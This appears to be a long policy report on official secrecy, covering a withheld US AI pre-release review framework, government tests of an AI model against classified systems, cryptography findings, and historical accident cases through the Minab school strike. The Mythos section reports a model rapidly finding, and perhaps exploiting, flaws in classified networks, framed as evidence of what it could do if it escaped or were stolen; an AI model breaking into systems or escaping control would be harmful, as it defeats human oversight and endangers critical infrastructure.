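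Some of the framework's contents leaked. People briefed at the White House meetings said it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported that the models would be kept in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who used them.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of government power, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records, with certain exemptions. It sued four agencies on 1 September. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the group said it wanted the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the rules for granting access, and that it was not seeking classified information.

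The group had reason to think the framework was unclassified. The executive order describes the test, but not the framework, as classified. On 3 August an unnamed White House official reportedly said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, still refused to release the main documents. The office's letter of 30 October came with an index of 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full. The table is based on Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

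| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; protection under another statute; privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners could use a model early | 46 | National security; protection under another statute; commercial confidentiality |

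The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. If the framework was unclassified in August, someone must have classified it after Protect Democracy asked for it. Executive Order 13526 allows classification after a request, but only document by document and with the personal involvement of the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official. Alternatively, the White House official may have spoken imprecisely, and parts of the framework may have been classified from the start. The letter warned of "grave damage to national security", a phrase that falls between the order's standards for Secret and Top Secret.

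The other statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects threat indicators and defensive measures. A set of rules for reviewing AI models isn't obviously either one. The claim of commercial confidentiality is stronger, because the government says it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists. That claim would justify hiding the names but not the framework, and the government did not make it for the framework.

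One privilege the government invoked protects advice given before a decision, whereas the framework appears to be a finished policy that officials discussed with outsiders. But the government also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which courts treat as harder to overcome, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. In a separate case about a memo on military strikes against boats, a judge rejected two weaker privileges this autumn but was still considering the presidential one.

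The companies that reviewed the framework know what it contains, and the judge can read the records in private. As of 6 November, the judge had issued no public ruling on the exemptions. Until there is one, outside researchers can't tell whether the government's review would look for the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### The Mythos tests

In the spring of 2026, US intelligence agencies worked with Anthropic to test its Mythos model on sensitive government systems. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a banking committee hearing on 11 June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

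An anonymous US official gave AP a milder account later that month, saying that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

The two accounts agree that Mythos found weaknesses quickly, but they differ on whether it entered any systems, and perhaps on how many were affected. Test logs should settle both points. Those logs almost certainly meet the criteria for classification, because they were produced for the government and describe weaknesses in secret networks. The intelligence committees can ask to see them. The public can't check either account, but disclosing how many systems the model entered, without naming them or explaining how it did so, would give an attacker little help.

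People had instructed Mythos to look for flaws, so neither account describes a control incident. The episode matters as evidence of what the model could do if it escaped or someone stole it.

### The June directive

On 12 June, the day after Warner spoke, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and the order relied on an export-control power that nobody had previously used to control access to an AI model.

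The Brennan Center wrote that the bureau had apparently acted on another company's tip about a loophole in the models' safeguards that foreign adversaries might use to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that the concern did not justify the response. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives also asked the government to reverse the decision, saying that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

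The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for selected trusted partners, without naming them or giving its criteria. The bureau then lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic could test its own safeguards, but could assess the concern only as far as officials explained it. The outside experts could compare models, but could not learn from this what evidence the bureau had received or what had changed by 30 June. Courts are a limited check because the main export-control statute exempts the bureau's decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

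The directive may not have been an isolated case. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei likens this to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models or say what legal power officials used, so his account is hard to check and hard to reconcile with an executive order that disclaims mandatory approval.

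### The December cryptography findings

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

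The government had already announced part of this. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks that day to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. The two messages are consistent if an attack is not yet practical but replacing the old encryption will take a long time.

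The legal status of the findings is unclear. Executive Order 13526 includes cryptology among the categories of information that can be classified, but the discoveries came from private companies, and their statement mentions restricted access rather than classification. Three press accounts describe a request from the NSA rather than an order, but differ on what it requested. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* relays a Financial Times account that the agency asked them to confine the work to small teams coordinating with it. VandeHei reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every lab complied.

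A few outsiders have received some information. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had been briefed but said it couldn't yet give all the details. Their statements make it unlikely that the companies invented or badly exaggerated the problem, but they don't let anyone else work out which systems are most at risk.

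Earlier the same week, Anthropic had published papers on a different finding, a theoretical attack on some of the newer encryption standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that independent cryptographers judged that attack impractical. Nobody could publicly assess the withheld weaknesses in the same way. Bitcoin fell sharply as investors tried to interpret the warnings, and a US official said that people did not have to hoard food.

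The companies have a strong case for withholding the methods while the world replaces its encryption, but a weaker one for withholding the dates. Exact dates might give a rival some idea of how fast the models work, but they would also show how long the companies and the government knew before warning anyone else. VandeHei reports that private discussions had been under way since the summer.

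## What happened when governments withheld accident findings?

When officials claim that documents must stay secret, outsiders can rarely judge the claim at the time, because the evidence for it is in those documents. Sometimes they can judge it decades later, after the government has released the file. This is possible to different degrees for three older accidents: an American bomber crash in 1948, a British reactor fire in 1957 and a British military helicopter crash in 1994. In a fourth case, the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, the findings are still unpublished and AI may have played a part.

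The same questions apply to all four cases: what did the government withhold, what reason did it give, what came out later, how long did that take, and who was harmed as a result?

### The 1948 bomber crash and the state secrets privilege

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire and the aircraft crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of its nine crew and three of the four civilian engineers on board. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the three surviving crew members' statements to investigators.

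The Air Force refused to release the documents. Its secretary formally objected that the aircraft had been on "a highly secret mission", and its chief lawyer swore that releasing them would seriously hamper national security. He offered instead to let the widows' lawyers question the three survivors, who could refresh their memories from their earlier statements but could not testify about anything classified.

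The trial judge ordered the government to show him the documents so he could decide for himself. When it refused, he treated negligence as proved and awarded damages, worth about $500,000 per widow in 2008 money according to the ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book*. An appeals court upheld his decision, but the Supreme Court reversed it in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). That ruling is the basis of the modern state secrets privilege, the US government's power to keep evidence out of court on national security grounds.

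The ruling set out how a judge should handle such a claim:

- Only the government can make it. The head of the department responsible must do so formally, after considering the matter personally.
- The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret. If the circumstances alone are convincing, the judge should not insist on reading the evidence, even in private.
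- The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe the claim. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no need is strong enough to override the privilege.

The justices never read the accident report. They reasoned that a report on a flight to test secret equipment would probably mention the equipment. They also thought the widows' need for the report was weak, because the widows had turned down the chance to question the survivors and nothing suggested that the equipment had caused the crash.

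That last point also counts against the Air Force, because if the equipment had nothing to do with the crash, the Air Force could perhaps have removed the passages about it and released the rest. The survivors were also an imperfect substitute for the report, since they could describe the fire but might not have known what maintenance the mechanics had left undone. The widows eventually settled for 75% of the original award.

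In early 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned online that the Air Force had declassified old accident records, and she ordered the report on her father's crash. The report showed that the Air Force had not made modifications that its own orders required to reduce the risk of engine fires. Her family saw negligence in the report and no secret worth protecting, and Barry Siegel, who wrote a book about the case, also found evidence of negligence but no secrets. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the families told the Supreme Court that errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew caused the crash, and that the secret project was unrelated.

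The families accused the Air Force of lying under oath and sued for the quarter of the award that the widows had given up, but they lost. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit said that perjury alone was not enough to reopen such an old case. The families had to prove "fraud upon the court," which meant an intentional fraud by an officer of the court that was aimed at the court and actually deceived it.

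The judges found that the Air Force's claim could reasonably be read as truthful. Its secretary had objected to disclosing the aircraft's "mission or information concerning its operation or performance", which the judges took to mean the workings of the B-29 as well as the equipment on board. The widows' own lawyers had read it the same way in the 1950s. In a footnote, the judges added that the accident report named the squadron running the project and gave the altitude the aircraft needed to reach. They thought it almost impossible to say, fifty years later, which details would have interested a Soviet spy. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Herring v. United States* opposed a final appeal, which the Supreme Court declined to hear in 2006.

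The families asked whether the report contained a secret that mattered, while the judges asked whether officials had lied in saying that it might. The Air Force may have made an honest but overly broad claim that happened to hide its own negligence. Nobody could have found that out in 1953 without reading the report. According to FAS, the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues that the Supreme Court had at least two better options: letting the award stand or having a judge examine the report in private. Later rulings and policies have limited the privilege somewhat, but courts still start from the 1953 test.

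### The Windscale fire

The two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. Their graphite cores stored up energy during normal operation, and staff had to release it periodically by heating the graphite. In October 1957 this procedure went wrong and fuel in one reactor caught fire. Staff discovered the fire on 10 October and put it out with water the next day. By then, radioactive iodine had spread over nearby farmland, and the authorities banned milk from an area of about 200 square miles.

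Sir William Penney, who ran Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, completed an inquiry by 26 October. He found that staff had reheated the core too soon and too quickly. He also found that the temperature sensors were in the wrong places for this procedure, staff had no adequate operating manual, and responsibilities within the organisation were unclear. He praised how the staff had dealt with the fire once they found it.

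The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, decided not to publish the report. That same week President Eisenhower had agreed to ask Congress to relax the law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information with Britain. Macmillan wrote in his diary that Penney had been scrupulously honest, but that publishing the report as it stood might put Congress's agreement at risk.

In November the government published an edited account instead. It blamed the accident partly on inadequate instruments and partly on the staff's errors of judgement, which it attributed to weak organisation. The account was broadly fair, but it left out most of the detail that explained why the staff had acted as they did. Some of the men who had fought the fire resented the emphasis on their mistakes for the rest of their lives.

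Penney's report became public in January 1988 under the rule that then opened most British government records after 30 years. Macmillan's diplomatic reason for withholding it had ended more than 29 years earlier. Congress changed the law in the summer of 1958, and Britain and the United States signed a nuclear defence agreement that July.

The report made Britain's nuclear programme look careless, and that might itself have made Congress hesitate, so it is hard to say whether Macmillan was protecting foreign relations or hiding embarrassment. The US now bans classifying information to avoid embarrassment, but an official in Macmillan's position could still lawfully classify such a report by citing foreign relations.

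The public learned more about Windscale than the widows did about the B-29. The government also published three follow-up reports, by committees under the industrialist Sir Alexander Fleck, on safety, organisation and the reactors' design. But local people waited much longer for a full account of the contamination. Until 1983, official estimates of the health effects left out polonium-210, a highly radioactive material that Windscale made for bomb triggers. A 2007 reassessment estimated that the fire may have caused about 240 cancers. Publishing Penney's report would probably not have settled the question of health effects, because he was mainly concerned with what had caused the fire.

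### The Chinook crash on the Mull of Kintyre

On 2 June 1994 a Royal Air Force (RAF) Chinook helicopter flying from Northern Ireland to a base near Inverness crashed in fog into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. The 25 passengers included almost all of Britain's senior intelligence experts on Northern Ireland.

Two air marshals who reviewed the RAF's inquiry found the pilots, Jonathan Tapper and Rick Cook, guilty of gross negligence. RAF rules at the time allowed that verdict on dead aircrew only if there was no doubt whatsoever. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2002 that the evidence did not justify the verdict, but the Ministry of Defence kept it in place. The government withdrew it in 2011, 17 years after the crash, because of an independent review led by Lord Philip. Nobody has established what caused the crash.

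The argument is now about whether the helicopter should have been flying. It was a Mark 2 (the RAF's HC2), a recently upgraded model with a computer that controlled its engines. The families' campaign points to concerns about that computer at Boscombe Down, the military's aircraft testing centre, which had suspended its own trial flights of the Mark 2. According to West Coast Today's *'Meet us and listen'*, a recent High Court judgment records that on the day of the crash a message from Boscombe Down stated "in strong terms that the HC2 should not be flown". The testers' objection doesn't prove that a fault caused the crash.

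The son of the late Lord Jauncey, who chaired the Lords committee, says the committee did not know of the concerns at Boscombe Down and would otherwise have approached its work "in a completely different way" (West Coast Today, *Son of Chinook crash inquiry judge calls for fresh review*). If he is right, an inquiry that Parliament set up reached its conclusions without some of the most important evidence.

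Other claims are less certain. According to West Coast Today's *New documents raise doubts about Chinook crash verdict*, campaigners say files released in 2026 show efforts inside the ministry to "close off" alternative explanations and strengthen the case against the pilots. The ministry did not respond before the article appeared. Sir Liam Fox, the defence secretary who commissioned the 2011 review, has said he may have been misled about whether the aircraft was airworthy.

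The families say the ministry told them that the files were sealed for 100 years to protect personal data, although the intelligence officers on board would have given it an obvious security reason for secrecy. In November 2025 a minister told the House of Commons that people could request some of the sealed documents, and a forces broadcaster requested some. The families then complained that the ministry had given the broadcaster sensitive personal, financial and legal information about them, according to LBC's *MoD accused of 'callous disregard' for Chinook disaster families*. If so, the ministry released the kind of information it said it had sealed the files to protect.

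The families asked for a new independent inquiry. The government refused because it considered the crash a tragic accident and six earlier inquiries enough, according to MyFinanceReporter's *Chinook Justice Campaign Escalates Fight for Public Inquiry After 30 Years* (2025). The families applied for judicial review of the refusal, and in July 2026 the High Court ruled that they had applied too late. West Coast Today's *Chinook families vow to fight on* reported that the judge did not rule on the merits of their evidence, and that the families plan to go to the European Court of Human Rights. On the day of the ruling, MPs approved the Hillsborough Law, which is designed to put public authorities under a legal duty of candour.

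The ministry is still going through its records. By 10 July it had recalled about 280 files from its archive, examined about 220 of them and ordered another 110. The families have submitted 225 questions, and the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, was due to report to Parliament by the end of September on the answers to 20 of them. Gaynor Tobias, whose husband died in the crash, asked how the ministry could be confident that no inquiry was needed before it had finished finding and reading the documents. The six earlier inquiries don't answer her question if they didn't have those documents either.

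### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts vary, with the Iranian broadcaster Press TV giving 168 deaths. The school was on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force.

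Two officials told Stewart and Ali that within days of the school strike, US military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible (*Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, which carried out the strike. He promised, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026).

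On 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the Iran school strike. Lawmakers had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. The Pentagon's explanation is that the investigation is still going on, but officials involved in it say it has been all but complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who said Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the elections on 3 November at the earliest. If they are right, the timing had more to do with politics than with security.

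Most of what the public knows about the investigation comes from unnamed officials interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). By their account, several smaller failures combined:

- Intelligence records still listed the site as military, although satellite images show that new walls had separated the school from the base by 2017. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.
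- The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and left little time to check each one.
- Staff prepared target lists with Maven, a military software platform made by Palantir that uses AI to combine more than 150 sources of data. Work that used to take hours took minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, and it isn't clear why.
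- Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the school.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Since the strike, it has added a feature that rechecks intelligence and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. The addition suggests that software could have made the check that some staff wrongly believed it was already making, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective. Investigators would need training materials, contracts and Maven's logs to establish what those staff had been told.

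Maven also used Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest" for the Iran campaign. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played in the strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he told Manson and Chang in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*. He also said that the use had not broken the company's policies and that he thought a human had made the final decision, as the company requires. It's hard to see how he could have verified either point without access to the records. An independent investigator who asked Anthropic for Claude's logs from that day would presumably also be told that the company doesn't know exactly how Claude was used.

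The main claims about Minab do not all have the same support.

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have; UN investigators and unnamed US officials agree | Very well supported, but the US has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The military relied on outdated intelligence | Unnamed officials; commercial satellite images | Well supported |
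| Staff relied too heavily on AI | Unnamed officials | Plausible, but nobody can check it against the unpublished report |
| Claude contributed to the error | No public evidence either way | Unknown |
| The strike was a war crime | A UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe so | A formal finding, but not a court judgment; the White House dismissed it |

The UN mission said in September that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* says the mission's report is not binding but could support later court cases. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* quotes a White House spokeswoman's reply that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

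An Iranian official says Iran has begun legal action in the United States and four European countries, though some of the cases were not yet registered. The claim comes from Press TV and Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), and both outlets are state-run. If an American court allowed a case to proceed, the US government could invoke the state secrets privilege it used against the widows in *Reynolds*.

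Congress may get the report sooner under the House's draft defence bill, which would require the Pentagon to give it to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. As with the reporting deadlines for AI developers, a lot depends on when the 30 days start, and they don't start while the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. The House version also wouldn't require the Pentagon to release the report to the public.

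After another investigation from the same war, the Army briefed the families of six American soldiers killed by an Iranian drone at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March. Its heavily redacted report runs to nearly 400 pages, and one of the November briefings lasted about three hours, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. The Army hasn't published that report either, and several relatives were unhappy with the answers, but it did prepare an unclassified version of events during the war. Press accounts mention no similar briefing for the families in Minab.

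Palantir's changes to Maven show that withholding the report has not stopped all learning from the strike. But other armed forces, other software suppliers and Anthropic cannot learn from findings they haven't seen. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk in military AI is that no one checks the result afterwards, rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

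### Comparing the cases

| Case | Withheld | Reason given | Delay | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29, 1948 | Accident report and crew statements | Military secrets | 51 years until a victim's daughter found the report | The widows, who gave up a quarter of their award |
| Windscale, 1957 | The full Penney report | In private, nuclear cooperation with the US | 30 years | Staff, and to some extent local people |
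| Chinook, 1994 | Ministry files and, allegedly, evidence about airworthiness | Personal data, according to the families | 17 years to clear the pilots; some questions open after 32 | The pilots' reputations and all the families |
| Minab, 2026 | The Pentagon's findings | Investigation still under way | Nine months so far | The victims' families |

In all four cases, the organisation that controlled the evidence might also have been at fault. The same people could therefore weigh the danger of disclosure against the damage to their own reputation, and nobody outside could see how they had done it. This doesn't prove bad faith, since the operator of a secret aircraft or reactor also knows most about its secrets.

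The investigations were often quick. Penney's took about two weeks, and the Pentagon's investigators suspected the right country within days. Most of the delay came afterwards, while officials decided what to release.

The causes that eventually emerged were also fairly ordinary: missed modifications, badly placed sensors and an out-of-date database. Investigators could have described most of them without explaining how the secret equipment worked. An AI agent's transcript may be harder to share safely, because it could help someone repeat an attack. But an adversary would learn very little from a finding that staff expected the software to run a check that it didn't run.

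The reasons for secrecy differed more than the results. The B-29 case was the only one in which the government formally claimed military secrecy and a court ruled on the claim. Macmillan's reason was diplomatic, the Chinook families say the Ministry of Defence cited personal data, and the Pentagon says its work on the Minab case isn't finished. Stricter rules on classification might therefore have helped the B-29 widows but done little for the others. A fixed deadline for publishing at least a summary would have been more useful in the Minab case, while the Chinook families mainly needed inquiries that could obtain all the relevant files.

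The British government's edited account of Windscale was also much better than none. It appeared within a month and identified problems with instruments and organisation as well as staff errors, but for 30 years readers could not compare it with Penney's report.

### Why famous cases are a biased sample

These four cases can show how secrecy goes wrong, but not how often. They are well known because secrecy caused an injustice, or at least appeared to. When officials withhold a report that contains a real secret and nobody suffers for it, there is usually no lawsuit, campaign or book, and the file may still be closed.

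Hindsight adds to the problem because it makes details in a 1948 document, such as a bomber's altitude and a squadron's name, look trivial. The Air Force had to judge their value at the start of the Cold War. The judges in Herring were right to be cautious about hindsight, even if they were generous to the government in other ways.

The bias can also run in the other direction, because cases in which an agency successfully hides its negligence don't become famous either. Loether found her father's report only because the Air Force had declassified old accident records and she happened to look.

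Governments have also chosen to publish findings quickly. After the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the Pentagon released a redacted report within about seven weeks, although journalists later challenged parts of the official account. A fairer test of secrecy would compare a random sample of declassified accident reports, including dull ones, with what officials said when they withheld them. The Air Force records that Loether used would be a reasonable place to start.

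## What happens when agencies keep evidence from one another?

Secrecy can also keep official investigators on the same case from sharing evidence. This happened in the American search for two al-Qaeda members in the weeks before 11 September 2001, and in Canada's investigation of the 1985 Air India bombing. Both cases are documented in unusual detail because public inquiries later examined the agencies' files. In both, officials thought the law gave them good reasons to withhold evidence, but they were often wrong about the law.

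### The wall

American investigators can get a court's permission for a wiretap in two main ways. In an ordinary criminal case, they must show probable cause that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit one of a list of crimes. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government must show a secret court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A FISA order against an American can last 90 days, compared with 30 for a criminal wiretap, and the target need not be told unless the government wants to use the results in an official proceeding. A prosecutor who couldn't meet the criminal standard might therefore be tempted to ask intelligence colleagues to get the evidence.

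An appeals court dealt with this temptation in a 1980 spying case, *Truong*. The government had tapped the suspect without a warrant, before FISA existed. The court accepted only the evidence gathered before the investigation became "primarily" criminal, which it said happened when Justice Department prosecutors took a central role. Several other courts applied this "primary purpose" test to FISA cases, as did the department during the 1980s.

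In 1995 the Attorney General issued procedures for contacts between the FBI and prosecutors. They allowed a good deal of sharing, but barred prosecutors from directing or controlling an intelligence investigation, or appearing to. The Justice Department's intelligence policy office read the procedures narrowly and acted as a "wall" that stopped FBI intelligence officials from talking to prosecutors about current investigations. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, in *In re: Sealed Case* (2002), traced this history and concluded that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 had never required the separation, because its definition of foreign intelligence includes evidence of spying and terrorism, and prosecution is one way to stop a spy.

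Officials applied a ruling about warrantless wiretaps to wiretaps with a court order. They wrote procedures to avoid even the appearance of a breach, then read those procedures more strictly than the wording required. Official reports in May 2000 and July 2001 found that worry about how judges might rule was hindering coordination. The deputy attorney general issued a memo clarifying the policy in August 2001.

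### The search for Mihdhar and Hazmi

In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. It learned that he had an American visa, and in March a cable reported that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not put Mihdhar on the State Department's watchlist.

The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of its 2004 report, describes a meeting in New York on 11 June 2001 with FBI agents investigating the bombing of the USS *Cole*, an American warship, in Yemen. An FBI analyst whom the report calls "Jane" showed the agents photographs taken in Kuala Lumpur, and they asked why anyone had been following the men in them. Jane had read NSA reports about the men's meeting there, but according to a notice on the reports, she was not allowed to share them with criminal investigators unless the intelligence policy office agreed.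 A CIA analyst in the room knew that one future hijacker, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. He said nothing, and later explained that he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would have spoken up if he knew anything.

Mihdhar got a new visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July.

In late August an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA found the old cables and saw what they meant. On 28 August Jane asked the New York office to find Mihdhar. She marked the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days. An agent investigating the *Cole* bombing wanted to help, but Jane told him he couldn't because he worked on criminal cases. She also told him to destroy his copy of the request because it contained NSA information. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die".

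The 9/11 Commission found that everyone involved was confused about the rules. The FBI wanted Mihdhar because of his possible link to the *Cole* bombing, so the agent could have looked for him under the existing criminal case. The NSA had approved passing its information to the agent. Instead, the office gave the search to one other agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked New York records and a hotel, and on 11 September he sent a request to Los Angeles.

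The 9/11 Commission thought that a bigger search might have found the two men, who were using their real names, though only with luck. It also thought the FBI could have held them on immigration violations or as witnesses. But the wall explains only some of these failures. It was meant to separate intelligence work from prosecution, so it doesn't explain why the CIA didn't put Mihdhar on a watchlist in 2000. It also doesn't explain why, in January 2001, the CIA failed to tell the FBI that a source they shared had recognised a senior al-Qaeda figure in one of the Kuala Lumpur photographs. That identification was in internal CIA reports that the FBI did not receive.

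In another case from that August, FBI agents in Minneapolis were investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student with little experience who wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The case agent thought Moussaoui might be planning a hijacking, and wrote a report for the civil aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). FBI headquarters refused to let him send it, and instead sent a summary that left out his suspicion of a hijacking. The agent's supervisor then had him visit the local FAA office to supply the missing information, but the FAA seems to have done nothing. Giving a regulator a fuller warning is of limited use if it has no plan for responding.

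### The Air India tapes

On 23 June 1985 a bomb in a suitcase destroyed Air India Flight 182 off the coast of Ireland, killing all 329 people on board. Most of the passengers were Canadian, and the plotters had built the bomb in Canada.

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) was less than a year old. Parliament had created it as a civilian agency after an inquiry found that the national police force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), had often violated civil liberties in its intelligence work. From then on, CSIS would collect intelligence and the RCMP would collect evidence.

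In March 1985 CSIS began recording the phone calls of Talwinder Singh Parmar, a Sikh separatist leader who later became the main suspect in the Air India bombing. Its staff listened to the tapes, wrote summaries and erased them. Under a manual inherited from the police, they should have kept each tape for at least ten working days after listening to it, and indefinitely if it "significantly incriminated" the target in subversive activity. The staff who processed the tapes had no regular access to the manual and disagreed about what "significantly incriminated" meant. In British Columbia they counted the ten days from when the tape was recorded instead of when they listened to it. Headquarters had asked offices in a February 1985 memo to keep incriminating tapes for up to a year, but the regions treated this as optional.

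CSIS erased more than 150 of the tapes and 54 survived, according to CTV News' *CSIS handling of wire taps hurt Air India case*. Fifty survived more or less by accident, because the translator in Ottawa had not got to them and nobody marked them for erasure, since no CSIS employee had reviewed them.

After the bombing, CSIS kept erasing new recordings of Parmar until 1986, when the Justice Department intervened because the victims' families were suing. John Major, a retired Supreme Court judge, led a public inquiry that reported in 2010. In *Key Findings Of The Bombing Of Air India Flight 182 Commission*, he described CSIS as "mesmerized by the mantra that 'CSIS doesn't collect evidence'". CSIS investigators had also destroyed their notes of what informants told them. But the police knew about the tapes, never asked CSIS in writing to keep them, and took months to make even a spoken request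 for them specifically. CTV News' *Former CSIS chief wishes tapes weren't erased* reported that a former head of CSIS said he had found nothing "nefarious" in the decision to erase the tapes, and that junior staff had followed the default policy.

Witnesses at the inquiry differed on how much the erasures mattered. Gary Bass, a deputy commissioner of the RCMP, was convinced that the tapes could have supported a conspiracy case, according to Brown's *Erased tapes held key to plot, Mountie says*. James Jardine, a former prosecutor, told the inquiry that they would have helped to show whether or not a person was involved. Jardine's more careful claim fits better with Major's conclusion that nobody can now tell what was lost. The erasures did harm the prosecution's position. In 2002 prosecutors conceded that CSIS had been unacceptably negligent and that this had violated the defendants' right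 to see the evidence. A judge acquitted two men in 2005, but mainly because he did not believe important prosecution witnesses.

Agencies had also held back information before the bombing. In early June Air India sent a telex warning that someone might hide bombs in luggage, and the RCMP did not pass it to CSIS or to Transport Canada, the department responsible for aviation security. Canada's signals intelligence agency had relevant secret material that it did not give to CSIS. CSIS officers following Parmar's group heard a test explosion in the woods, mistook it for a gunshot and left it out of their threat assessments. Major found that a competent analyst with all the government's information would have concluded that the flight was at high risk. He also found that matching bags to passengers, a precaution known at the time, would have prevented the bombing without any secret intelligence.

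### Why officials held evidence back

CSIS feared that the RCMP would expose its sources and methods. For months the two agencies argued over whether the RCMP could use CSIS wiretaps to apply for search warrants. They eventually agreed that the RCMP could use them if it described CSIS only as a source of known reliability. The fear was reasonable, since the RCMP later revealed a witness's identity by accident, and she had to enter witness protection two years early. Someone murdered another important witness before the trial, on a day when the police camera at his home was not working properly.

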